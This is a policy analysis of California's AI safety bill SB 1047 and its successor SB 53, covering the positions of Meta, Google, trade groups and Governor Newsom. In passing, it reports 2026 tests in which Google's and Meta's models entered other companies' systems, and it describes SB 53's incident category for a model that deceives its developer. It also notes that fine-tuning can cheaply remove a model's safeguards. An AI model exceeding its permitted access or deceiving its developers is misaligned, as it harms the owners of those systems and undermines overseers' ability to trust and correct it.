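The shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers more than any other provision, and legislators rewrote it several times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces an early definition that covered all copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could have meant anyone. By 5 June the definition covered only copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster operator. It also excluded models obtained under a standard licence without individual negotiation, which is how most people got Llama. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill,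 thought the changes only clarified what the definition had always meant.

The California Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion hard to interpret, and the amendments of 20 June replaced it with a simpler list, which included derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Because even an unaltered copy counted as a derivative, this already excluded downloaded copies of Llama, and the final text made this clear.

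The committee's staff wrote in June that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no kill switch. In August, Zoe Lofgren's letter for the House Science Committee Democrats still warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. That worry is reasonable for a customer of a closed model, whose supplier can cut off access with or without SB 1047, but it did not apply to a company running its own copy of Llama.

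The separate shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters could still have affected users of open models, but only if they rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which few startups would have done.

### The $10 million fine-tuning threshold

Legislators also changed when someone who altered a model took over responsibility for it. Under the 5 June draft, this happened when fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuners would have needed to know the original figure, so the draft required developers to supply enough information to calculate it. The 20 June amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which fine-tuners could check from their own records.

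The August amendments added the cost condition. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the bill's backers, presented it as further protection for open source, because anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations as a developer. No agency could change the amount. The amendments also made clear that each person's own fine-tuning had to reach the full threshold, so a startup would not become responsible just because earlier users had done most of the fine-tuning needed to reach it.

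To count as a new developer, a company had to meet both the $10 million condition and the computing condition, though many summaries mention only the first. If a startup had fine-tuned a covered model released by Meta, the results at the 2024 price of about $1 million for 10^24 operations would have been as follows.

| Startup's fine-tuning | Operations | Above $10 million? | At least 3 × 10^25? | Who has the developer's duties |
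|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million at 2024 prices | 2 × 10^24 | No | No | Meta |
| $12 million at 2024 prices | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Meta |
| $12 million after prices fall by two-thirds | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | The startup |

At 2024 prices, a startup would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning to reach 3 × 10^25 operations and count as a developer under the bill. The bill's second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, would have made no difference until computing became roughly three times cheaper. After that, it would have exempted small companies that passed the computing threshold for less than $10 million.

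But Meta would still have been responsible for the altered model. The August amendment made it harder for a startup to become a developer, which left the original developer responsible for more altered copies than under the June draft. This threshold helped the people who altered open models but not the company that released them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited the threshold, and the limits on what developers controlled, as evidence that the bill reflected the open-source community's concerns.

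The final text also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within the computing limit. Under a literal reading, the $2 million copy in the table would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so Meta would have had no duties specific to it.

Neither side seems to have read the bill that way, and a court might well have rejected that reading, since cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove safeguards. The copy might also have become a derivative once its user combined it with other software, a case the definition lists separately. Either way, Meta's protocol would have had to address the risks of changes after training, including fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

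### Who should answer for cheap alterations

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives the usual reading, that the original developer remained responsible for a model after any fine-tuning below the thresholds. Critics thought this defeated the purpose of the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce still warned in its *Floor Alert* that the bill would prevent developers from open-sourcing large models. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the August changes did little about the "real concerns" of academic institutions and open-source communities.

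Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, had set out the objection a week before those changes. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that trying to control users would threaten users' privacy. They particularly objected to having to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives.

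Supporters replied that a developer who publishes weights knows that somebody will alter them, and should therefore include alteration in the risks it assesses before release. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argues that if responsibility ended with the first alteration, a developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo and not be responsible for what happened afterwards. In Mowshowitz's view, that would be close to having no rules for open models.

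The supporters have the better argument about removing refusals, because removing them is cheap and predictable, and Meta could test for it. The critics' case is stronger when someone adds something new to the model, as in the trade groups' example of fine-tuning on weapons data. An attacker might spend $9 million on that, and no test before release could cover every dataset someone might use. The reasonable care standard would have given Meta some protection, but how much would have depended on the court.

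### Whether Meta would have released fewer models

Understanding AI suggested that legal uncertainty alone might be enough to discourage open-weight releases. For example, criminals might use a future Llama in a major cyberattack, while thousands of companies used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Meta might argue that the benefits made the risk reasonable, but the article questioned whether anyone could predict how a court would respond, so cautious lawyers would advise against releasing the weights of any covered model. The later change to reasonable care would have helped Meta somewhat, because negligence law often weighs a risk against the benefits of taking it.

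Lofgren noted that Meta had decided in July 2024 not to release in Europe an advanced model that handled images as well as text. She attributed the decision to Europe's precautionary rules. This was one decision about different laws, but it makes Meta's warning more credible.

Meta also had reasons to keep releasing models. In an essay published with Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by sharing its server and data centre designs, and had benefited from outsiders' improvements to its software. Meta might have accepted some legal risk to keep gaining from openness.

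Some supporters did not mind if the bill stopped certain releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. He accepted Meta's prediction but denied that the result would be bad. His argument holds for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but not for a harmless one that a company withheld because its lawyers were nervous.

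### Whether startups would have suffered

As Wiener said, SB 1047 did not cover startups, but Meta's argument was about the models startups build on. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Y Combinator event in July that open-weight models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. Lofgren wrote that smaller companies could use advanced models only because larger ones had made them available.

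But the loss would have been limited to models above the thresholds. Startups could have kept using every Llama model Meta had released, and any later one that cost less than $100 million to train. The largest models are also hard for small companies to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes, which is too much to fit on ten 80-gigabyte chips. Most startups would choose a smaller version or pay another company to host the model.

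The gap between open and closed models might have grown over time. Understanding AI described a possible market in which the best models were closed and the open ones much weaker, so startups would increasingly depend on suppliers who might also be their competitors. Developers also use large models to help train small ones, so withholding the largest models could have made the smaller ones worse too.

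Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published after the bill passed, expressed a related concern that regulators would not have to raise the computing threshold as models proved safe. The final text did require the agency to update the threshold every year and to target models posing a significant risk, but it left the new numbers to the agency's judgement.

Startups might also have turned to foreign models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models moved ahead even though the bill failed. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported a comparison by the Chinese company Xiaomi in which its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models, ahead of two other Chinese systems. This weakens Stoica's prediction as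 an argument against the bill, though SB 1047 might have sped up the change.

### Whether fewer open models would mean less safety

Sherman's reported claim that the bill would make AI less safe came without an explanation, but others gave one. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote that researchers and regulators can examine an open model more easily than a closed one. Outsiders may then find a fault that the developer missed. Defenders can also adapt an open model to protect their own networks without sending confidential data to another company.

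Anyone, including attackers, can download open weights and remove the safeguards in private. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability after release cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Closed developers can let selected researchers study a model's weights without publishing them. This gives the public some of the benefit of open release at less risk, although the developer chooses who studies the model.

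In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Lofgren cited its report against SB 1047, but the agency was judging the evidence available in 2024, while the bill concerned larger models that did not yet exist. The agency's findings support leaving Llama 3.1 unrestricted, as SB 1047 would have done, but do not establish that a much more capable model would be safer with its weights public.

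### Google's open models

Google also released open-weight models, called Gemma, but no press account reports any statement by Google about how SB 1047 would affect them. Korte and Gardiner's summary of Alice Friend's letter mentions only innovation and known risks.

Google had much less at stake. Its largest Gemma model at the time, with 27 billion parameters, came out two days after Sherman's letter. Google trained it on 13 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. Google did not release the weights of its most powerful models, the Gemini series, so it had the control over them that Meta lacked over its open-weight models. It could therefore have continued to release Gemma while meeting the bill's duties for any Gemini model above the thresholds.

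### Meta's releases since the veto

Meta became less committed to open release even though SB 1047 never took effect. In July 2025 the advocacy group Tech Oversight, a frequent critic of the company, accused it of abandoning the developers it had drawn to Llama. Tech Oversight's *CA Updates, Big Tech's Big Ugly Handouts in Trump Budget Bill* called Meta's change of direction a significant setback for those developers. Later that month Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

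Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, whose launch Axios reported in April 2026, was a closed model. But in August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. The Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg used the occasion to call for lower American barriers to open models.

Meta now decides model by model whether to publish the weights, and it made that change without being subject to the duties Sherman had objected to. Legal risk therefore can't be the only reason Meta would keep its best models closed. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, many people would probably have blamed the bill for Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed.

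## The final bill, the companies' response and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the six weeks between, Meta made one short statement about the bill and Google apparently made none in public.

Meta at first declined to discuss the amendments, the Los Angeles Times reported on 16 August. The amended draft did not appear until 19 August, so this refusal is limited evidence of the company's position. Anthropic, whose concerns Wiener said he had taken into account, also withheld its opinion until it could see the text.

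When the bill cleared the Legislature on 29 August, Meta issued an unsigned statement, which CalMatters quoted. Meta called the bill "well intended but not ready to become law" and predicted that it would stifle AI development in California, hurt business growth and jobs, and break with the state's tradition of open-source innovation.

Of the four objections Rob Sherman had listed in June, Meta repeated only the one about open source in this statement. It left out the claims that the bill would make AI less safe and that it relied on missing standards. Meta may still have believed both, since a press statement has little room for argument. But it didn't mention any provision or amendment, and it could have issued the same statement in June. "Not ready" is milder than Sherman's claim that the bill fundamentally misunderstood AI, because it suggests that more work might have produced an acceptable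 bill, though Meta didn't say what work was needed.

Wiener had already described a related prediction that companies would leave California as "tired". He said opponents had made the same claim about the state's 2018 laws on data privacy and net neutrality, and it had not come true. Those examples don't apply to Meta's point about open source, because Meta could stop publishing its models' weights without moving anyone out of California.

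In June, Google's formal position was to oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They then amended it substantially. No public statement by Google on the amended bill has turned up from before the veto, though the company may have made one or written privately to the governor. It is unknown whether Google told anyone which of its conditions the amendments had failed to meet.

Reporters seem to have had nothing newer from Google either. A Reuters report on Anthropic's August letter, carried by ThePrint, relied on earlier letters for Google's and Meta's views. It also attributed to Meta a warning that The Markup had quoted from Google, that California would become unfavourable to AI development and deployment. After the bill passed, CalMatters listed Google as an opponent, but that could also have come from the June letter.

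### The coalition letters

Trade associations said much more about the final bill. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent its *Floor Alert* to Assembly members in August and its *Request for Veto* to Newsom on 6 September. *Floor Alert* acknowledged that amendments had addressed the penalty of perjury and the timing of training. *Request for Veto* mentioned only perjury, as an example of changes "at the edges of the bill". Both documents maintained that the bill was fundamentally flawed.

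In the September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that operators of computing clusters would have to collect identifying data from customers and predict whether those customers meant to train a covered model. It warned that customers would move to cloud providers outside the United States. Google is a cloud provider and so had a direct interest in the issue, but no reporter attributed the complaint to the company.

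The coalition also claimed that the definition of critical harm included "automated phishing campaigns", meaning mass emails that trick people into giving up passwords. That was misleading, because only a campaign that did catastrophic harm would have counted.

The coalition's complaint about the thresholds was better. It wrote that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it judged models by computing power and cost, so a cheaper model could cause the same harm and escape the law. The coalition suggested an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps building on guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Newsom's veto message later included versions of both points.

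Neither Google nor Meta signed the September letter, whose fourteen signatories were all associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The text of the August alert names only CalChamber and refers to the others as the "above organizations", so it is unclear from the text whether either company joined.

The Nation (2024) reported that TechNet's members included Google, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic took a different view of the amended bill, so membership does not prove that a company agreed with the letter.

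On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress announced a coalition's request for a veto in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). NetChoice also published the request. The signatories called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the changes, according to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. Chamber of Progress signed the request, but its members Google and Meta did not.

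The two companies thus left the public argument against the final text mostly to their associations, as they had in the spring. There is no evidence of why they did so. Companies often lobby this way, and it has an advantage for a company like Google, which had promised governments that it would test its models and might not want to sign a letter against a law that required testing.

### Anthropic and the employees

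Anthropic viewed the amended bill more favourably. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as halfway between the original and the one it had asked for. It believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Amodei agreed with Sherman that the science of AI safety was immature, and accepted this as a reason not to write detailed rules too early. But he thought the bill would help the science mature, because courts would consider a developer's safety protocol when judging its liability, which would give developers a reason to invest in better tests.

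Amodei also thought compliance was probably feasible "for companies like ours". Anthropic had already adopted a safety framework of the kind the bill required, and it sold access to closed models. He wrote that Google and OpenAI had such frameworks too and that some companies still had none. He did not name Meta, which had not yet published a framework and would also have had to consider what other people might do with the model weights it released. His letter is therefore better evidence that Google could have complied than that Meta could.

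Anthropic remained concerned that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, and that the rules for auditors might in practice become another way of enforcing the law in advance. It also thought that the deadline for reporting incidents was too short and that the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. Google and Meta had not publicly commented on those protections. Amodei partly blamed the bill's backers for the strength of the opposition, because he thought they had not taken the problem of unnecessary burdens seriously until very late.

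Some of Google's and Meta's staff supported the bill. On 9 September, the day it reached Newsom's desk, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement of support from around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The employees wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

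Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the total number of signatories at 113. It cites a San Francisco Standard count of those who then worked for companies that opposed the bill. Nineteen were at Google DeepMind, fifteen at OpenAI and three at Meta. These are tiny shares of the companies' staff, and people who sign a public statement are not a random sample of their colleagues. Others may have agreed but been unwilling to contradict their employer.

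The statement is more useful as testimony from people who worked at these laboratories than as a poll of staff opinion. They thought the testing was feasible, which counts against any claim that nobody could do what the bill required. Their view does not contradict Sherman's narrower claim that no agreed benchmarks existed.

### What Newsom wrote

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) described the main question as whether the state should decide what to regulate by the cost and amount of computing used to develop a model, as SB 1047 did, or by evaluating a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

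Newsom argued that smaller, more specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the law could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

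Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a law could be too lenient on a small model built for virology and too strict on a large one used to write birthday poems.

The criticism about small models is the better of the two, because SB 1047 would have required no tests of a cheap model, however dangerous it was. But for large models, the thresholds only determined who had to test and prepare. The risk determined whether the developer could release the model and what safeguards were appropriate. The maker of the poem-writing model would still have had to write a protocol and pay for audits, because the same model might also help someone attack a power grid, even if most customers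 wanted poems.

Newsom's questions about deployment also suit some harms better than others. Whether a model handles sensitive data or is used for critical decisions matters a great deal when the user is a hospital or an employer, but asking this is of little help against a terrorist. Supporters of the bill had already made that argument about rules on uses. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight was based on anonymous supporters of the bill, repeated it after the veto.

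The table compares Newsom's message with the main objections that the companies and the CalChamber coalition had made.

| Objection | Who made it | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would harm innovation | Google, Meta and the coalition | Agrees that it might |
| The law should depend on how people use AI | The coalition; Meta only in part | Agrees, with emphasis on where a system is deployed |
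| The bill would do little about known risks | Google | Praises other bills on "specific, known risks" but accepts action before a catastrophe |
| Small models can also be dangerous | The coalition | Agrees |
| The required standards do not exist | Meta and the coalition | Asks for rules based on evidence and mentions federal guidance still in development |
| Developers would be liable for what they cannot prevent | Meta and the coalition | Does not discuss it |
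| The bill would discourage open-source release | Meta and the coalition | Does not discuss it |
| A state law would fragment regulation | Meta and the coalition | Rejects it as a general objection |

Newsom's veto message did not mention open source, which Meta had made central to its objections in June and raised again in August and September. He may have thought that the amendments had dealt with the problem, or that his reference to "innovation" covered it.

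Newsom's point about small models could even have led to a law that Meta liked less. A law based on a model's risk, regardless of its size, might have applied to Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered. Astral Codex Ten went too far in doubting that anyone else shared Newsom's view of small models, since the CalChamber coalition had made the same criticism three weeks before the veto. But the coalition used the criticism to argue against SB 1047 and did not ask legislators to cover more models, so the blog was probably right that hardly anyone wanted a broader bill.

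Newsom openly disagreed with opponents on two matters. He rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI risks that affect national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that "bad actors" should face clear and enforceable consequences. The coalition had used "bad actors" for people who misuse models, but Newsom did not say whether the term could include a careless developer.

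Newsom did not propose wording that would have made the bill acceptable. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the text. In August, Newsom's spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times that his office did not typically comment on pending legislation.

Both companies welcomed the veto in statements printed in The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. Google's Jenn Crider thanked Newsom for "helping California continue to lead in building responsible AI tools" and said she looked forward to working with him and the federal government on "appropriate safeguards". She did not criticise any part of the bill, but her thanks are the clearest sign that the August amendments had not satisfied Google, since a company content with the final text would have had little reason to welcome the veto.

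Speaking for Meta, Jamie Radice repeated the company's August predictions almost word for word. She added that Meta supported "responsible AI regulations" and would work with lawmakers on "better approaches", but did not describe any.

### What can be known about influence

Google and Meta got the veto they wanted, and many supporters of the bill thought the technology industry had secured it with money or pressure. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* claimed that Google had "lobbied hard" against SB 1047. The public lobbying figures are too general to show how much Google lobbied against the bill.

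Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the Legislature, the governor's office and state agencies from January through June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That total covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, and the companies almost certainly did not divide it equally among them. They had good reason to spend heavily on another bill that year, which would have made them pay news outlets for their content.

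The period also ended before the August amendments and more than two months before Newsom received the bill, so even a precise figure for SB 1047 would not have included any lobbying for a veto in September.

Newsom had personal and financial ties to the industry, including to Google. The newspaper reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and that its former chief executive Eric Schmidt gave more than $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. People connected with Google therefore had a chance of being heard, but there is no evidence that any of them spoke to him about SB 1047.

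Most accounts of private influence concern investors. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten listed Ron Conway, an investor and longtime donor to Newsom, first among the people to whom the governor might owe favours. Its sources had supported the bill and were partly guessing.

Newsom may also have decided to veto the bill without anyone persuading him. He had warned against over-regulating AI at a symposium in May, a month before Google and Meta sent their letters. CalChamber's coalition quoted a remark of this kind back to him in September, which suggests that it was appealing to a view he already held. Trade associations had been campaigning since March, so the industry may have influenced the view he expressed in May, but that view can't have come from the two companies' letters.

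California also depends on the industry for tax revenue. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. If she was right, the companies' size would have mattered even without lobbying. Prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, which made a veto politically easier.

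Days before the veto, Newsom said that SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, and he did not say who had called. He had recently signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google and Meta.

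## Objections to a separate state law, and positions on later laws

In June 2024 Rob Sherman told California officials that SB 1047 would fragment regulation, and Google warned that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Both complaints are about a state acting on its own, so they could apply to almost any demanding California law on AI models. The companies' later behaviour helps show how much these complaints mattered to each of them, compared with their objections to the bill's requirements.

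### Fragmentation and competitiveness

Reporters did not print Sherman's reasons for the claim about fragmentation, but the usual argument is that states could impose different requirements on the same model, which a developer trains once and offers everywhere. If California required incident reports within 72 hours and Texas required them within ten days, on a different form, the developer could comply with both at some extra cost. It would be harder to comply if the two states required different precautions before training, because both rules would apply to the same training run. The developer would have to follow the stricter rule for everyone, so one state's legislators would in effect be deciding for the whole country.

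Google complained about the bill's effect on where companies would choose to work. Wiener answered this best in his August 2024 letter to Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, where he wrote that the bill's duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were located. A developer that moved its engineers to Nevada but kept its Californian customers would still have had the same duties.

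In her letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might also try to avoid the bill by incorporating elsewhere or not releasing models in California. On Wiener's reading, neither would have worked unless the company gave up all its business in the state, which is hard to imagine Google or Meta doing.

A court might have read the state's powers more narrowly. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them. That ruling gives states considerable power over products sold within their borders, but California would have found it harder to defend a rule about how a Texas company trained a model for customers in Ohio.

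Wiener's answer to Google also strengthens Meta's objection. If California can regulate every developer that does business there, the other 49 states can do the same, and a developer would face all their rules at once, wherever it is based.

Wiener mainly replied that nobody else was going to act. He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) similarly described the states as taking the lead because Congress had yet to act. According to The Markup, Wiener also pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

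He was right to worry about the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued in March 2024 that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety, but this looked much weaker a year later. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Washington had still "largely declined to act".

### What SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report. The Senate had passed an earlier draft by 37 votes to none in May, and the Assembly passed the final version by 45 to 7 in September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

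SB 53 is a good test of the companies' objections because it came from the same senator as SB 1047 and kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations, but dropped most of the duties they had opposed. The comparison below relies mainly on the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Disputed point | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No comparable ban; the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
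| Safety standard | Reasonable care | The developer's own published framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

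The main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train a model above the threshold and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

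Sherman's complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" therefore mostly doesn't apply to SB 53. The committee's staff wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that thought no good test existed for some risk could say so. The weakness is that a company with a vague framework has less to live up to than one with a precise framework.

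Meta's complaint about liability also applies much less to SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office stated in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. The committee's summary lists no duty to test or protect copies that other people have altered. The law does not forbid Meta from publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but Meta would still have to issue a report on the model and address catastrophic misuse in its framework.

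SB 53's penalties are also far smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 100 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadlines. SB 1047 would have required reports of some events that had harmed nobody. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 2026 cases in which Google's and Meta's models entered other companies' systems during tests might have counted as incidents under SB 1047, but probably would not under SB 53 unless someone was hurt or a model had deceived its testers in that way.

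Legislators made several of these concessions late, in response to opponents. A July version would have required audits from 2030, and the maximum penalty was at one point $10 million. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers confidentially send the state their assessments of models used only inside the company.

Two provisions deal with fragmentation directly. One bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier models. The other lets the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of California's reporting rules. Neither provision addresses differences between California and other states, which no California law could remove.

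### Where the two companies stood on SB 53

This time, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty (2025), a technology advocacy group. The group also reported that most industry executives stayed neutral in public. Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reported that after the signing, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". This was much more favorable than anything Meta had said about SB 1047.

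Google's position on SB 53 is less clear. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta and Anthropic but not Google, and no statement by Google for or against the bill has turned up elsewhere. Google may have accepted the bill, or it may have preferred to argue against state laws at the federal level.

Trade associations openly opposed the bill. In September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Google and Meta were not on the list. The Assembly committee's staff recorded those three associations as opposed unless amended, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. Tech Policy Press reported that CCIA and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto. The bill contained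 no release ban, audits or new liability, so associations that wanted it vetoed probably object to almost any state regulation of these models.

Meta praised SB 53 even though it was as much a separate state law as SB 1047, which suggests that fragmentation alone was not decisive for the company. SB 53 omitted SB 1047's ban on release, its damages and its duties concerning altered copies, the provisions closest to the complaints that Sherman and Kevin McKinley had stressed.

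But Sgro spoke after Newsom had signed, when criticism could no longer stop the law and might have annoyed a governor whom Meta still needed. *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), a Hawaii Tribune-Herald report from the following day, named Meta and Google among the companies warning that state AI laws would burden the industry. The companies' requests before the outcome was known are a better guide to what they wanted.

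### Requests to the federal government

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, a power called preemption. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include, and Google and Meta both replied.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information*, dated 13 March 2025, Google asked for federal policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development" (quoted by TechTarget). SB 1047 had been such a rule, and so was SB 53, which Wiener was already preparing.

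EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) reported that Google wanted federal legislation on AI, including a comprehensive privacy and security framework. It also reported that 781 AI bills were then pending across the country. That number makes the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more plausible, though most bills never pass and few of these concerned the training of large models.

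In its March 2025 submission, Google also argued that a developer often cannot see or control how others use its model and so should not be responsible for their misuse. In 2024, reporters had attributed the complaint about uncontrollable misuse only to Meta. Alice Friend's letter, written nine months before the submission, may or may not have made the same argument.

The argument fits Google's open Gemma models better than it fits Gemini. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, even if its contracts with business customers limit how closely it is allowed to look at their data.

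Less is known about Meta's submission. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* complained that the large platforms had submitted "long wishlists" of risks they did not want to be liable for and laws they did not want to obey. It also said Meta cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, to support policies Meta had been lobbying for before DeepSeek became well known. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* found that the submissions it compared, including Meta's, broadly favoured consistent rules over a patchwork but differed on how to achieve them.

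In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the effort, reported in June that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A company that objects to fifty different state rules should want one national rule, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without creating any federal safety duty. If the Financial Times' report is right, both companies were ready to accept no rule at all on the subject. The House provision did not depend on Congress ever passing a national law, though the companies might reply that one would have been easier to pass once state rules were blocked.

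In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* described OpenAI, Meta and Google as still pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating their AI businesses. Five states, including Texas and California, had by then passed significant AI laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not by itself overturn SB 53 or any other state law, because that takes Congress or a court.

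### Meta's spending on state elections

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Legislature, POLITICO reported that Meta was setting up a California super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The PAC, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California, would support candidates of either party who favoured lighter regulation of technology, and AI in particular.

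Brian Rice, a Meta vice president for public policy, explained the decision by saying that Sacramento's approach to regulation could hold back AI and endanger California's lead in technology. Like Google's similar warning in 2024, this doesn't account for companies that can't escape a California law by moving. It may still be right about investment, because a company might hire elsewhere to reduce its exposure to Sacramento's politics in general, including tax or employment laws.

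Meta put $20 million into the committee. By February 2026, according to The New York Times, it was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics across the country, through this committee and others. That is roughly eighty times the nearly $800,000 that Google and Meta together spent lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different activities and places.

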